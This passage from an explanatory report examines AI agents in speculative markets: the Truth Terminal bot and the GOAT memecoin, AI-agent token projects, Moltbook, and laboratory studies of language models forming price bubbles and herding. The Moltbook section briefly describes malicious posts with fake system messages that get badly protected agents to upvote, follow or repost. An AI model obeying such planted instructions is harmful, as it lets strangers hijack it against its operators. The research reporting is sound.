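GOAT's holders then tagged the bot constantly, and on 11 October it posted an endorsement. The token's market value was about $1.8 million before the bot began promoting it and $300 million by the following Wednesday, according to CoinDesk's *Crypto Degens Baited an Experimental AI Bot Into Promoting a Memecoin* (2024). It peaked near $1.3 billion in mid-November. By 19 December it had fallen to $510 million, according to McGrath's *Ew* (2024) in Fortune. In August 2026 Delta's price page, *Goatseus Maximus*,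 listed it at about $14 million, 99 per cent below the peak.

GOAT's peak market value of $1.3 billion was its price at the time multiplied by the number of tokens, about a billion, not the amount buyers had paid. In October 2024, the newsletter amistrongeryet illustrated the difference with an imaginary cryptocurrency whose inventor creates 150 million coins, sells one to a friend for a dollar, and is then worth $150 million on paper. GOAT had many more buyers, but its holders could not all have sold at the peak price either.

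### Who chose the posts and who got the money

Truth Terminal could not post anything without Ayrey, who approved the replies the model drafted or asked for alternatives. He told Walker that he tried to pick the reply that best represented what the model intended. In his interview with Agnew, *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he described steering through branches of possible text towards the novel ones.

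Ayrey asked the model several times whether it supported GOAT, and approved the post after every answer came out in favour. Their consistency is weaker evidence of the model's preferences than it seems, because traders had filled the bot's feed with posts about GOAT, and what the bot read could sway its answers. Ayrey said at the time that "100% of all of its probability branches right now are coin shilling" and that he would have to rethink how the bot handled mentions.

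Ayrey also managed the wallet. The money in it came from Andreessen's grant and strangers' gifts, not from trading. The gifts were often other memecoins, sent by holders who hoped the bot would promote them too. According to IQ.wiki, the wallet held 1.93 million GOAT, worth about $832,000, when GOAT's market value was above $400 million. That was roughly 0.2 per cent of all the tokens, so when GOAT's price rose, almost all of the gain went to other holders. At the August 2026 price, the same tokens would be worth about $27,000.

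Gifts of other memecoins made the wallet much more valuable for a while. Walker gives two figures for its peak value on paper, $50 million and $66 million. Selling that many thinly traded tokens would have pushed their prices down, especially once other holders noticed the bot selling.

The money could buy little extra reach. The bot cost about $60 a month to run when it asked Andreessen for help, so his grant alone would have paid for almost 70 years of posting. It was already posting dozens of times a day. A faster computer would not have helped, because the limits were readers' patience and Ayrey's willingness to approve more posts.

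Some of the gains went into the project. By the end of October 2024, Ayrey had a chief technology officer and a head of security. CryptoRank reported that he later set up a foundation authorized to hire staff and buy the chips that AI models run on. But two venture capital firms and a private investor fund his research laboratory, Upward Spiral. Fame may well have helped to attract them. If so, attention led to AI spending in a way that does not depend on the token's price staying high.

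The project has outlasted the boom. The bot had nearly 250,000 followers by October 2025, when GOAT had already lost most of its value. According to Solana Compass' guide to the project, *Truth Terminal*, Ayrey still approves the posts in 2026, and a non-profit meant to own the wallet until the law allows an AI to own property is still incomplete. The project is far from entrenched, since no institution depends on it and Ayrey could stop it at any time by declining to approve its posts.

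### How much of the rise was the bot's doing

GOAT's value had risen 450-fold before the endorsement, from about $4,000 at launch to $1.8 million. It then rose another 167-fold in less than a week. The endorsement probably contributed, given the timing, but traders were also promoting GOAT to each other, and journalists were writing about a bot that was getting rich. Many later buyers were probably responding to that story rather than to the bot's posts.

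McGrath reports that the total value of memecoins rose by $41 billion, or over 40 per cent, after Donald Trump's election in November, reaching as much as $137 billion. GOAT roughly quadrupled between mid-October and its peak, so the general boom explains some, but not most, of its rise.

Hackers profited from Ayrey's audience without using his bot. On 29 October 2024 they took over his personal X account and used it to promote a fake token named after the Infinite Backrooms, his experiment with the two Claudes. They made about $600,000 before the price collapsed, according to Solana Compass.

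Two interpretations of the case appeared within days of the endorsement. Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* suggested that AI companies had plenty of attention but too little revenue, and that memecoins "turn attention into money". The newsletter amistrongeryet essentially argued that the story was about crypto rather than AI, since people had found a bot funny, coached it into saying silly things, and given it money for fun.

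The sceptical reading fits the evidence better, though it understates the model's role a little. The bot's jokes did attract an audience, and without them there would have been no GOAT. But much of the appeal came from its being the first bot to get rich this way, which a second bot cannot copy. Measuring the bot's own power would have required an experiment that nobody ran, in which Ayrey let it endorse tokens chosen at random and compared them with similar tokens it ignored.

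### The tokens that followed

The same bot proposed the name Fartcoin in one of its conversations and gave the token some publicity, but an unknown person launched it on Pump.fun in October 2024. Its market value passed $1 billion within two months and nearly doubled in a week when most memecoins were falling.

A more ambitious project, ai16z, offered a token linked to an investment fund that an AI agent was supposed to run. Its name was a play on Andreessen's firm, a16z. The token's market value peaked at $2.72 billion on 9 January 2025, but the fund never held more than about $23 million, so at the peak buyers were paying over a hundred times the value of the assets. By the end of November 2025 the fund held about $139,000. The project, renamed ElizaOS, also produced free software for building agents, which other developers can keep using whatever happens to the token.

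Those figures come from *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026), the most thorough study of these projects. It followed 925,323 wallets that had held the tokens of 11 projects, including Truth Terminal, ai16z and Zerebro. The tokens fell 88 to 99 per cent from their peaks, with an average fall of 93 per cent. Part of that was a general slump, since SOL, the main token of the blockchain the projects used, fell 54 per cent from peak to trough over the period.

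About 28 per cent of the wallets made money and 62 per cent lost money. The top 1 per cent of the winners, 2,590 wallets, took $1.81 billion, or 81 per cent of all gains. Most of the losers lost very little. The median wallet holding ai16z was down $3.93, and the median GOAT wallet was down a cent. These figures count wallets rather than people, and one trader can run thousands of wallets.

The study's estimate that holders lost $191.7 million in total is much less reliable than its findings of large price falls and lopsided gains. Yu and colleagues estimated profits from daily balances, treating any increase as a purchase at that day's price. If a founder received a million free tokens when they traded at $5, and the price then fell to 25 cents, this method would record a loss of $4.75 million, even though the founder paid nothing. The project averages also imply that one project, Aiccelerate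 DAO, accounts for about $166 million of the total loss, though it had only about 10,000 of the wallets.

In nearly every project, the treasury (the pool of assets the agent was supposed to manage) was largest after the token's price had peaked, often days or weeks later. This timing is the most useful result for assessing the feedback loop, because it shows that the money arrived when the public was already losing interest. ai16z's managed assets never reached 1 per cent of the token's peak market value, so very little of the enthusiasm became capital that an AI system could use.

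It is also unclear how much the AI systems did. In a broader group of ten projects, Yu and colleagues found only three that traded with pooled funds. They could see the transactions on public blockchains but could not tell whether software or a person had started them. ElizaOS's developers told the researchers that language models "cannot trade well" without human insight. All three researchers have ties to crypto firms, either Pantera Capital or Ava Labs, so they have no obvious reason to make the field look bad. The developers' assessment may be out of date, because models have improved a great deal since the study period ended in November 2025.

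Even this sample makes the field look more successful than it is, because it includes only projects with a public treasury and an actively traded token. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) started from 1,837 AI-related token listings on CoinGecko, a price-tracking site, and found that 545 of them, almost 30 per cent, had no market value. Most tokens are never listed on such a site. More than 17,000 agents had launched on the platform Virtuals Protocol alone by September 2025.

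Like Pump.fun, Virtuals has survived by selling the means to speculate, and it has done far better than the agents on it. It lets anyone create an agent with its own token, and buyers of these tokens must first acquire the platform's token, VIRTUAL. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) examined 13 agent projects with listed tokens and found that Virtuals had about 90 per cent of their combined value, or $409 million, while most tokens for particular applications were worth less than $1 million.

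### Moltbook

Truth Terminal had a human audience. Moltbook, a discussion site that opened on 27 January 2026, let AI agents post for each other, though people could join in. It reported over 1.5 million sign-ups by 2 February, according to *Let There Be Claws* (2026). *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (Ayan, 2026) found only about 175,000 active agents across 2.19 million posts from the site's first 61 days.

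Nearly 63 per cent of the posts were short strings of code that claimed newly created tokens, rather than conversation. An agent would post a command to claim, for example, 100 units of a token called CLAW, and a separate website would read the post and credit the agent's account. Outside developers had introduced the system, and it spread as people set up their agents to take part. On the busiest day, 9 February, these commands made up 96 per cent of the 371,221 posts. The surge levelled off later that month.

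The curve looks like a rush for free tokens that was over in a few weeks. It should have kept rising if token-claiming had drawn in ever more agents. Ayan counted posts, not prices, so his data do not show whether anyone made money. The activity attracted little attention even from other agents. Only 8 per cent of the token commands received a comment, compared with 61 per cent of ordinary posts.

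Posts that discussed crypto in words fared somewhat better. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found that they received 35 per cent more comments than other posts but scored 64 per cent lower in the site's voting. The comparison is rough because the study identified crypto posts by keywords that included "molt", which is also part of the site's name. The study also found signs that a few operators ran many of the accounts promoting tokens. One person with a script may therefore control many of the agents praising a token, and Ayan could not determine which agents were acting independently.

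Moltbook did reveal one new way to capture attention. *When Agents Talk* (2026) identified over 3,000 malicious posts, including financial scams and fake system messages written to make other agents upvote, follow or repost. A badly protected agent may obey an instruction hidden in a post without needing to be persuaded as a human reader would. This could make agents' attention much easier to capture than people's, but it would affect prices only if the agents had money to spend.

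### Agents with wallets, and agents that bet

Writing about Moltbook in his newsletter in February 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic asked what would happen once people gave agents a currency to trade with each other. Cryptocurrency makes this technically easy, because a program can hold the keys to a wallet and no bank has to approve the customer.

*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) describes emerging payment systems for AI agents. One standard, x402, lets a website charge an agent in stablecoins, tokens designed to keep a steady value, usually a dollar. Google and a group of payment companies have introduced another, called AP2. With these tools an agent could sell a service and spend the proceeds on data or computing without a person approving each payment. The agent would then be able to turn money into more AI output itself, a step Ayrey had to do by hand.

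But the ability to spend money does not help an agent earn it. An agent that trades from a public wallet is also at a disadvantage because rivals can study its habits. If it regularly buys a certain kind of obscure token, they can buy first and sell to it at a higher price. A wallet in an agent's name is also weak evidence that the agent is independent. Ayrey managed the wallet of Truth Terminal, the paper's best-known example of an agent with a wallet.

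Some agents bet on prediction markets, and the same paper's list of current uses includes agents that do this with software from the Olas network. These markets suit language models because the questions are in plain words and news reports often contain the relevant evidence. An agent that correctly judges an event to be 60 per cent likely, and buys a contract at 50 cents that pays a dollar if the event happens, gains 10 cents on average before fees.

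Prediction markets are a poor place to repeat what happened with GOAT. A promoter might talk the price of a contract up from 50 cents to 70 and sell to latecomers, and the jump might attract press coverage, as earlier jumps on Polymarket did. But on a set date the contract pays a dollar or nothing, however many people are talking about it. A memecoin has no such date. The exception is a bet on something the promoter controls. If a market offered a contract on whether Truth Terminal would mention a certain token by Friday, whoever approved its posts could decide the result.

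## Price bubbles in markets of language models

GOAT's price rose because of a bot's posts, human enthusiasm and a general boom in memecoins, and nobody can fully separate their effects. Laboratory markets avoid this problem by having several language models value or trade a simple asset, usually with no promoter and no news. Researchers then check whether the price moves away from the asset's fundamental value. If it does, the cause must be how the models respond to prices and to each other.

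### A market run on forecasts

The most useful design is older than language models. Hommes, Sonnemans and colleagues (2008), in *Expectations and Bubbles in Asset Pricing Experiments*, asked groups of six people to forecast a share's price over 50 periods. Nobody traded. A computer turned the forecasts into demand for the share and calculated its price with a formula that the participants did not see:

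price = (average forecast of the next price + 3) ÷ 1.05

The price is the average forecast plus 3, divided by 1.05. The 3 is the average dividend per period, and the 1.05 reflects the 5 per cent interest a bank would pay instead. The fundamental value is 3 ÷ 0.05, or 60, and the participants had enough information to work this out. An average forecast of 60 gives a price of 63 ÷ 1.05, or 60. An average forecast of 100 gives 103 ÷ 1.05, or about 98.

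Optimistic forecasts therefore nearly come true. A forecast 40 too high produces a price 38 too high, because the formula passes on about 0.95 of any change in the forecast. If everyone forecasts the last price they saw, the loop gain is also about 0.95, so the gap between the price and 60 shrinks by only about 5% each round and takes 14 rounds to halve. With a gain so near 1, a small permanent bias also has a large effect on the price. If everyone always forecasts the last price plus 1, the price settles at 80 instead of 60.

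A bubble requires forecasters who expect a rise to continue. *Coordination on bubbles in large-group asset pricing experiments* (Bao, Hennequin and colleagues, 2019) identifies which forecasting rules are strong enough to produce one. Suppose the price has gone from 60 to 70. If everyone expects a further rise 0.4 times as large, they forecast 74, the next price is about 73, and the movement soon dies out. If everyone expects a further rise 1.3 times as large, they forecast 83, the next two prices are about 82 and 96, and the swings keep growing. The price formula still passes on only 0.95 of a change in the forecast, but the forecasters turned a price rise of 10 into a forecast 23 above the original 60, so the gain in the first round is above 2.

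People do forecast like this. Prices soared in five of the six original groups, reaching as much as 15 times the fundamental value. They crashed only after forecasts hit a ceiling of 1,000, which the experimenters had not mentioned in advance. A few reckless individuals probably did not cause the bubbles, because Bao and colleagues found large bubbles in six of seven markets with 21 to 32 people. The participants could not see each other's forecasts, so they must have aligned their own by watching the price.

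### Fifteen models in the same market

In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) gave this task to 15 language models, keeping the original instructions almost unchanged. Each market contained six copies of one model and ran for 50 periods. The researchers counted a bubble if the price stayed above 300, five times the fundamental value, for at least three periods in a row.

| Forecasters | Runs | Runs with a bubble | Average price compared with 60 |
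|---|---|---|---|
| Humans (2008) | 6 | 83% | 240% above |
| o3-mini | 6 | 100% | 617% above |
| OLMO-Think | 17 | 100% | 608% above |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 | 100% | 325% above |
| Qwen3-32B | 15 | 40% | 212% above |
| o3 | 6 | 100% | 142% above |
| Seven other models | 6–20 each | 0% | 4% below to 26% above |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6 | 0% | 1% above |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 6 | 0% | equal |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 6 | 0% | equal |

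Five models formed bubbles. Seven others never did, but at least 79 per cent of the agents running on each made systematically biased forecasts. The last three stayed at or very near 60.

Most of the bubbles grew too fast to be rational bubbles. In a rational bubble, every forecast comes true and the gap between the price and the share's fundamental value of 60 grows by 5 per cent each period, so an investor earns as much from the share as from the bank. All of o3-mini's bubbles and 95 per cent of Qwen3-14B's grew significantly faster than that, but only one of o3's six did.

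Qwen3-14B's bubbles were the closest in size to those of human groups, but their shape was different. Its prices peaked after about 7 periods and then took almost 9 to lose half their value. Prices in human groups took about 16 periods to peak and only 3 to lose half their value.

Saxena and colleagues argue that bubbles come from models of middling ability. A weak model does not detect that a price rise is accelerating, a strong one calculates the fundamental value of 60 and keeps forecasting it, and one in between extrapolates the acceleration. This explanation fits most of the 15 models, but o3, which the study counts among the frontier or near-frontier models, formed a bubble every time.

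An experiment on a single model is more convincing than the comparison between models. Qwen3-14B has a switch that turns off its step-by-step reasoning. Bubbles formed in all 20 runs with reasoning on and in none of the 40 runs with it off. When the model was told to look for accelerating trends, with reasoning still off, bubbles formed in about half of another 40 runs. Users therefore cannot assume that a model that reasons for longer will invest more steadily.

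Memorization may partly explain some of the calm results. o3, Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-4.1 could all name the original study when shown only the instructions, and a model that can recall the study may also recall that 60 is the right answer. But o3 still produced bubbles despite recognizing the study. *Experience Does not Eliminate Bubbles* (Kopányi-Peuker and Weber, 2018) had already reported something similar in people.

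### Why a calm model joins a bubble

Investors use many different models, so Saxena and colleagues also built a market from six models. Two of them had formed bubbles on their own, two had been biased without forming any, and two, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini, had kept the price at or near 60. The researchers ran this market 50 times, changing only the random seed. A bubble formed in 52 per cent of the runs. The price hardly moved in another 30 per cent and wandered without forming a bubble in the remaining 18 per cent.

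In 12 per cent of the runs, trouble came only after a fairly quiet first half, so early calm was a poor guide to safety. Reducing the randomness of the models' answers did not remove the variation between runs. These results come from only one combination of models, and others gave consistent results.

The two bubble-prone models could not have pushed prices this high alone. If Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini had kept forecasting 60, the price could not have risen much above 650, even if the other four models had forecast the ceiling of 1,000. Actual prices went well above 650, so at least one of these two calm models must have raised its forecast.

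The scoring rule explains why. A perfect forecast earned 1,300 points, and an error of 7 or more earned nothing. Suppose five agents keep forecasting 300 and the sixth forecasts the fundamental value of 60. The average forecast is 260 and the price is about 250, so the sixth agent is wrong by 190 and earns nothing every round. Forecasting the fundamental value earns points only if the others do it too, so each agent has to anticipate the others' choices, as in Keynes's newspaper competition.

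To see how a model's forecasts change, Saxena and colleagues placed one other model among five copies of Qwen3-14B. They tested GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash in turn, and both first forecast the fundamental value of 60 but later abandoned it. GPT-5 Mini did so gradually, blending the fundamental value with the trend before switching fully to the trend. Gemini-3-Flash soon began to estimate what the other participants would forecast and based its own forecast on that. It earned an average of 536 points per period, compared with 320 for GPT-5 Mini.

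The two newcomers had opposite effects on how fast prices rose and fell. In a market of six Qwen3-14B agents, prices took an average of 6.6 periods to peak and 8.6 to lose half their value. Replacing one agent with Gemini-3-Flash shortened these times to 6.1 and 5.9, while replacing it with GPT-5 Mini lengthened both to 9.2. Gemini-3-Flash earned its points by moving with the others, so its forecasts pushed the price further in the direction it was already moving, especially on the way down. GPT-5 Mini's compromises slowed the market but made its own forecasts worse.

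Gemini-3-Flash's explanations sometimes referred to the price formula, which was not in its instructions, so it had probably learned how the experiment worked from its training data. Its advantage over Qwen3-14B may therefore be smaller in a market nobody has written about. Even so, an owner choosing between the two models by their scores would pick the one that made the bubbles sharper, so private reward would still conflict with market stability.

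### When models place the orders

*Bubble Formation and (In)efficient Markets in Learning-to-Forecast and Optimise Experiments*, by Bao, Hommes and Makarewicz, reports a human experiment in which prices strayed further from the fundamental value when people chose how much to buy and sell than when they only submitted forecasts. An experimental market that uses forecasts alone may therefore understate how far prices would stray if participants traded.

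Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, had 14 models submit buy and sell orders in a simulated auction. Twenty copies of a model each started with 100 units of cash and 4 shares. In each period, cash earned 5 per cent interest and each share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability. After 20 periods, the experimenters bought back every share for 14. The average dividend of 0.7 divided by the interest rate of 0.05 is also 14, so the fundamental value stayed constant. The instructions stated this value.

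Many of the models still overpaid. With Llama 3.1 70B, the price was typically off by more than 10 on an asset worth 14. With Llama 3.3 70B, a newer model from the same family, it was off by about 0.2. The same developer therefore made both the worst performer and one of the best, so a model's brand did not predict its behaviour.

The agents expected recent price rises to continue, and they acted on their expectations much more consistently than private investors do. Human investors often forecast a gain and then leave their portfolios unchanged. An AI agent has no paperwork to put off, and Ouyang and Sui point out that the forecast it writes becomes part of the text from which it produces its order. Beliefs therefore affect trades more strongly than in a human market, which would raise the loop gain if the beliefs were equally wrong.

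The agents also wrote notes to themselves, and when the price was above 14, these more often described a plan to buy an overpriced share and resell it. Ouyang and Sui conclude that the agents joined bubbles knowingly. The notes did predict the agents' orders, but another language model scored the notes, and written reasoning can be misleading. *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes, 2025) describes a bubble among GPT-3.5 agents that began to burst when one agent lowered its forecast, even though it explained that forecast by saying the price would rise further.

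Ouyang and Sui then tried to change the agents' behaviour. They listed 20 habits of thought that economists have linked to bubbles and wrote two instructions for each, one encouraging the habit and one discouraging it. Every agent in a market received the same instruction. Without any of them, the average price was 16.96. Encouraging agents to chase trends raised it to 22.28, and encouraging them to believe that a new era had begun raised it to 22.53. Discouraging them from projecting past prices forward lowered it to 14.73, which removed three-quarters of the overpricing. (The paper's text calls these numbers scores for the agents' reasoning, but those scores run from 0 to 1, so the numbers only make sense as prices.)

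Many of the other instructions made little difference, and a few had effects that look odd at first. Encouraging fear of losses lowered the price to 14.09, almost exactly the right value, presumably because it made the agents less willing to overpay.

Ouyang and Sui suggest that regulators could require steadying instructions in commercial trading systems. The experiment is good evidence that the wording of instructions matters, but weaker evidence for the policy. The instructions worked on agents that already knew the share was worth 14, and no regulator could supply that number for a real company. All the agents also received the same instruction. If one owner secretly removed it from an agent, that agent could profit by following the trend, as Gemini-3-Flash did, unless so many others obeyed the instruction that no trend appeared.

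### Earlier and calmer results

Older studies mostly found that language models steadied a market. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) compared six models with 19 groups of people, using almost the same asset as Ouyang and Sui, again worth 14. The average human price was typically off from that value by about 21, while prices in markets of Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o were off by less than 1. When the six models traded together, two of three markets stayed near 14 and one formed a bubble, though a smaller one than people usually produce.

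The same two models did much worse in Ouyang and Sui's experiment, with typical errors of about 4 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 5 for GPT-4o. This later experiment was shorter, included practice rounds and used different instructions, but nobody has shown which difference mattered. A ranking of models from any one of these markets therefore deserves little trust. The comparison with people is more trustworthy, since even Llama 3.1 70B's errors were only about half as large as those of Henning's human groups.

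Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found similarly mixed results in a market much like the Hommes market, where prices also moved by about 0.95 of any change in forecasts. With GPT-4, prices quickly settled slightly above 60, while with GPT-3.5 they swung widely and never settled. The researchers then reversed the feedback so that high forecasts led to low prices, as when farmers who expect high prices plant too much. Prices with GPT-3.5 then reached 60 within about 25 periods. The direction of the feedback mattered as much as the model, which is a reason to examine how a market works before blaming its traders.

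### Telling a model about reflexivity

If models help to form bubbles because they follow trends, explaining Soros's theory to them might make them more careful. Park tested something close to this in the forecasting study described earlier, which used data from the dot-com bubble and the financial crisis of 2008. Accuracy rose for some models and fell for others. Gemini 3 Pro, the third model in the study, improved from 54.9 to 59.0 per cent with 60 months of history and to 56.9 per cent with 36 months. Averaged over the three models and both lengths of history, adding earnings data and the full theory raised accuracy by only about 1 percentage point, which could easily be due to chance.

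Every group's instructions, including the comparison group's, described the stages of boom and bust, so the study measured the effect of adding an explanation of why those stages happen.

When Park's instructions explained the mechanism but not how it works at each stage, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to identify an overpriced market correctly but predict a fall too early. A trader who correctly identifies a bubble but sells too early can earn less than one who ignores it. During the dot-com years, a strategy of holding shares when a model forecast a rise and cash when it forecast a fall never beat just holding shares, whichever model and instructions Park used.

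In a market where forecasts set prices, early pessimism of this kind would slow the growth of a bubble. Knowledge of the feedback could also lead a model to add to the bubble, since Gemini-3-Flash used its knowledge of the Hommes market to ride the bubbles. Park's experiment cannot show which would happen because its forecasts had no effect on prices.

### Adding posts and news

The Hommes market leaves out attention. *TwinMarket* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds it by giving 100 simulated investors, all running on GPT-4o, a social network as well as a stock market. The agents read posts, voted on them, looked up real Chinese financial news from 2023, traded, and then posted their own views. The network ranked posts by votes and recency, so a new post with 9 net votes appeared above a day-old post with 99.

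According to the survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), optimistic beliefs spread through the network and became self-fulfilling bubbles in simulations with up to 1,000 agents. These simulations come closer than the other experiments to reproducing the first half of the proposed loop, in which posts affect prices.

Yang and colleagues designed TwinMarket to imitate human investors, not to find out what language models do by themselves. They based each agent's profile on the records of real investors on a Chinese trading site. One profile described a man who sells winners quickly, often buys more of a losing investment and usually does worse than the market. If an agent follows such a profile and trades badly, the simulation is working as intended. TwinMarket shows that posts and prices can reinforce each other when investors behave like this, but it gives little reason to think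 an AI agent told to make money would behave the same way.

Outside news can steady prices or disturb them. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), the fundamental value changed over time for reasons unrelated to trading, and prices followed it more closely when language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. Random trading is a low standard for comparison, but the result shows that models can help prices track value when they have information from outside the market. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), by contrast, cites an experiment in which models that read the same misleading commentary mispriced an asset together.

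### From the laboratory to a real market

The biggest difference from a real market is that bad forecasters in the Hommes market never lose their influence. If an agent earns nothing for 49 periods, its forecast still counts for one-sixth of the average in the fiftieth. In a real market it would have lost money, and its orders would have shrunk. MacKenzie argues that such losses limit the power of mistaken beliefs, but that limit is absent from the Hommes market. Ouyang and Sui's agents had limited cash, which may be one reason their bubbles were smaller.

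The design also assumes that everyone cares about the next price. Anufriev, Chernulich and Tuinstra (2021), in *Asset price volatility and investment horizons*, found no bubbles among people with longer investment horizons. This supports Keynes's view that a market's stability depends on how many of its investors look to long-term income. It also means that an AI agent's instructions about how long to hold an asset could matter as much as its intelligence.

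The laboratory market probably corrects mispricing more strongly than real markets do, because interest of 5 per cent per period pulls the price back towards 60 fairly firmly. If a period is one trading day and interest is 5 per cent per year, the same formula passes on more than 99.9 per cent of a change in forecasts to the price, so almost nothing pulls the price back except the traders' own beliefs about value.

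None of these markets contains the full feedback loop between speculation and AI. Models could not buy computing with the points they earned for accurate forecasts, and Gemini-3-Flash's higher score did not give it a second vote. The experiments are evidence about a smaller loop within the full one, in which prices and forecasts change each other. The gain in this smaller loop can exceed 1 for a while with no human involved.

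The newest models tested in the Hommes market are GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash, both well behind the best models of late 2026, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with current models. Stronger models would almost certainly calculate the fundamental price of 60, but the results so far suggest that they would abandon it among trend followers, because doing so earns more.

The nearest recent evidence comes from a simpler kind of market. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) had models trade in a double auction, in which buyers and sellers both post prices and groups of people usually find the price that balances supply and demand. The models' markets converged on that price less well than human markets did, and their behaviour varied greatly between model families. The experiment had no bubble for the models to profit from, so speculation does not explain their difficulties.

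## Whether AI traders act alike

In the Hommes market, Gemini-3-Flash joined bubbles by predicting what the other forecasters would do and doing the same. Traders can also end up on the same side of a market without watching each other. In February 2025 Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, warned that AI agents told to maximise profit may converge on the same strategies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed’s Barr Says AI’s Speed Presents Risks at Wide Scale* (2025).

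### Copying, common news and common mistakes

A thousand AI agents might sell the same share on the same morning for different reasons. They may be herding, which means copying other traders instead of acting on their own information. They may all have read the same profit warning and correctly judged that the share is worth less. Economists call this spurious herding because no agent copied another. Or the agents may all have misread the warning in the same way because their owners chose the same model or models with similar training. Such shared errors are the danger of model monoculture, in which many users rely on the same or similar AI models.

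Whether to intervene, and how, depends on why AI traders act alike. If they sell on accurate news, the price moves to its correct level, and more sellers get it there sooner. Hiding other traders' orders would prevent herding but would not correct a shared mistake. A wider choice of models would help with shared mistakes only if the models make different ones. *Penalize the Common Trade* (2026) adds that trades affect the market in the same way whichever models produced them, and that two funds that built different models may still make the same trade.

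Whatever the cause, the effect on the price depends on how far the orders cancel out. Suppose each of n traders places an order that varies around zero with variance s², counting purchases as positive and sales as negative. Suppose also that any two traders' orders have correlation r, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The variance of the total is the sum of n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of r·s². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average order:

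s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

If 100 traders place unrelated orders, each with variance s², the variance of their average order is s²/100. The average order is then typically a tenth the size of one trader's, because most purchases and sales cancel. If the correlation r between any two traders' orders is 0.25, the variance is about 0.26s² and the average order is typically half the size of one trader's. Adding a million more traders would hardly reduce the variance, because it can never fall below r·s². A very large crowd with a correlation of 0.25 therefore moves the market about as much as four (1/r) independent traders with the same total size.

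### Whether better models agree more

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* estimated this correlation for seven language models. Each model chose trades in the same 64 scenarios, which varied the gap between a share's price and its value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' opinions. The researchers subtracted the part of each trade that a simple response to the gap could explain, since buying an underpriced share helps to correct the price. They then measured how closely the remainders matched for each of the 21 pairs of models.

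More capable models, as judged by general tests of knowledge and reasoning, matched each other more closely. Capability and whether the same company had made both models together explained roughly half of the variation between pairs, though sharing a maker had no significant effect. Averaging more models together lowered the variance of the remainder from 0.021 for a single model until it levelled off at 0.010. That implies a correlation of about 0.48, so a large crowd of these models would act like about two independent traders.

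The trend with capability is less certain than the significance tests suggest, because each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, and one unusual model could affect all six. A higher r also doesn't necessarily raise the floor of r·s². If better models trade less erratically, s² falls, and the floor may fall too. The remainder includes sensible reactions to trends and analysts' opinions as well as mistakes, so part of the agreement may be spurious herding.

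In the paper's market simulation, agreement among the models helped when they had accurate information and did serious damage when they did not. In one test, every agent read eight comments each round, all claiming that the displayed fair value was 25 to 30 per cent too high and telling agents to trade on a lower figure. When language models made all the trades, the price strayed five to seven times as far from the true value as it did with random traders alone.

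When the comments were neutral, every order the models placed pushed the price towards its true value. When the comments were misleading, that share fell to 68 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three. The random traders had an unfair advantage because they read nothing and so could not be misled. A better comparison would give the same comments to people, some of whom would presumably believe them too.

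### Do models follow the crowd?

Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2026) found less herding among language models than among people. Their paper, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated an experiment that other researchers had run with 32 financial professionals. An asset starts at a price of 50, and an event may have changed its value to either 0 or 100. If it has, traders receive private signals that are right 70 per cent of the time. Each trader also sees the earlier trades, then buys, sells or does nothing.

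In one version, everyone knows that the event has happened, and traders always do best by following their own signals. In the other, the dealer who sets the price doesn't know whether earlier traders had any information, so the price adjusts too slowly and following the crowd can be profitable. In this version, the professionals bought on good signals and sold on bad ones in 51 per cent of decisions and herded in about 6 per cent. The four language models followed their signals in 97 per cent of decisions and never herded.

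The AI traders resisted the crowd partly because they ignored useful evidence from earlier trades. In one session, the earlier traders had bought four times and sold once, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet planned to sell if it received a bad signal, reasoning that the asset would then be worth 30. But given the earlier trades, the asset was worth 83 even after a bad signal, so the model should have bought.

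Hansen and Lee then gave the models guidance on making the most profitable decisions. Herding rose from zero to 47 per cent of decisions, and the average payoff roughly quadrupled. A trading firm would have a strong reason to give its agents similar guidance, so the models' default behaviour may be a poor predictor of how they would trade for a firm.

Reversing the colours of trading signals led models to make the same mistake without copying each other. When green meant good news and red meant bad, the models never traded against their signals. When Hansen and Lee reversed the colours, the models bought on bad news or sold on good news in a quarter of their decisions. They had presumably learned the usual meanings of the colours from human writing, which all large language models are trained on.

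Agents can herd less without their orders becoming less correlated. Each agent in the experiment received its own signal, so their trades varied when they acted on those signals. Agents in a real market often read the same headlines. If they trust the headlines and ignore one another, they may buy or sell together without herding.

Models follow the crowd in some other tasks. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) showed agents one another's current recommendations, and every model moved away from the choices it made independently. Most of the models designed to reason step by step moved less than the others. GPT-5's herding was close to the level found among people in an older study of song downloads, though the tasks were too different for an exact comparison. In *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026), by contrast, agents told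 to follow the crowd when choosing a trading style did so hardly more than agents without that instruction. Whether a model herds seems to depend heavily on the task and the wording.

### Identical models in a run on a fund

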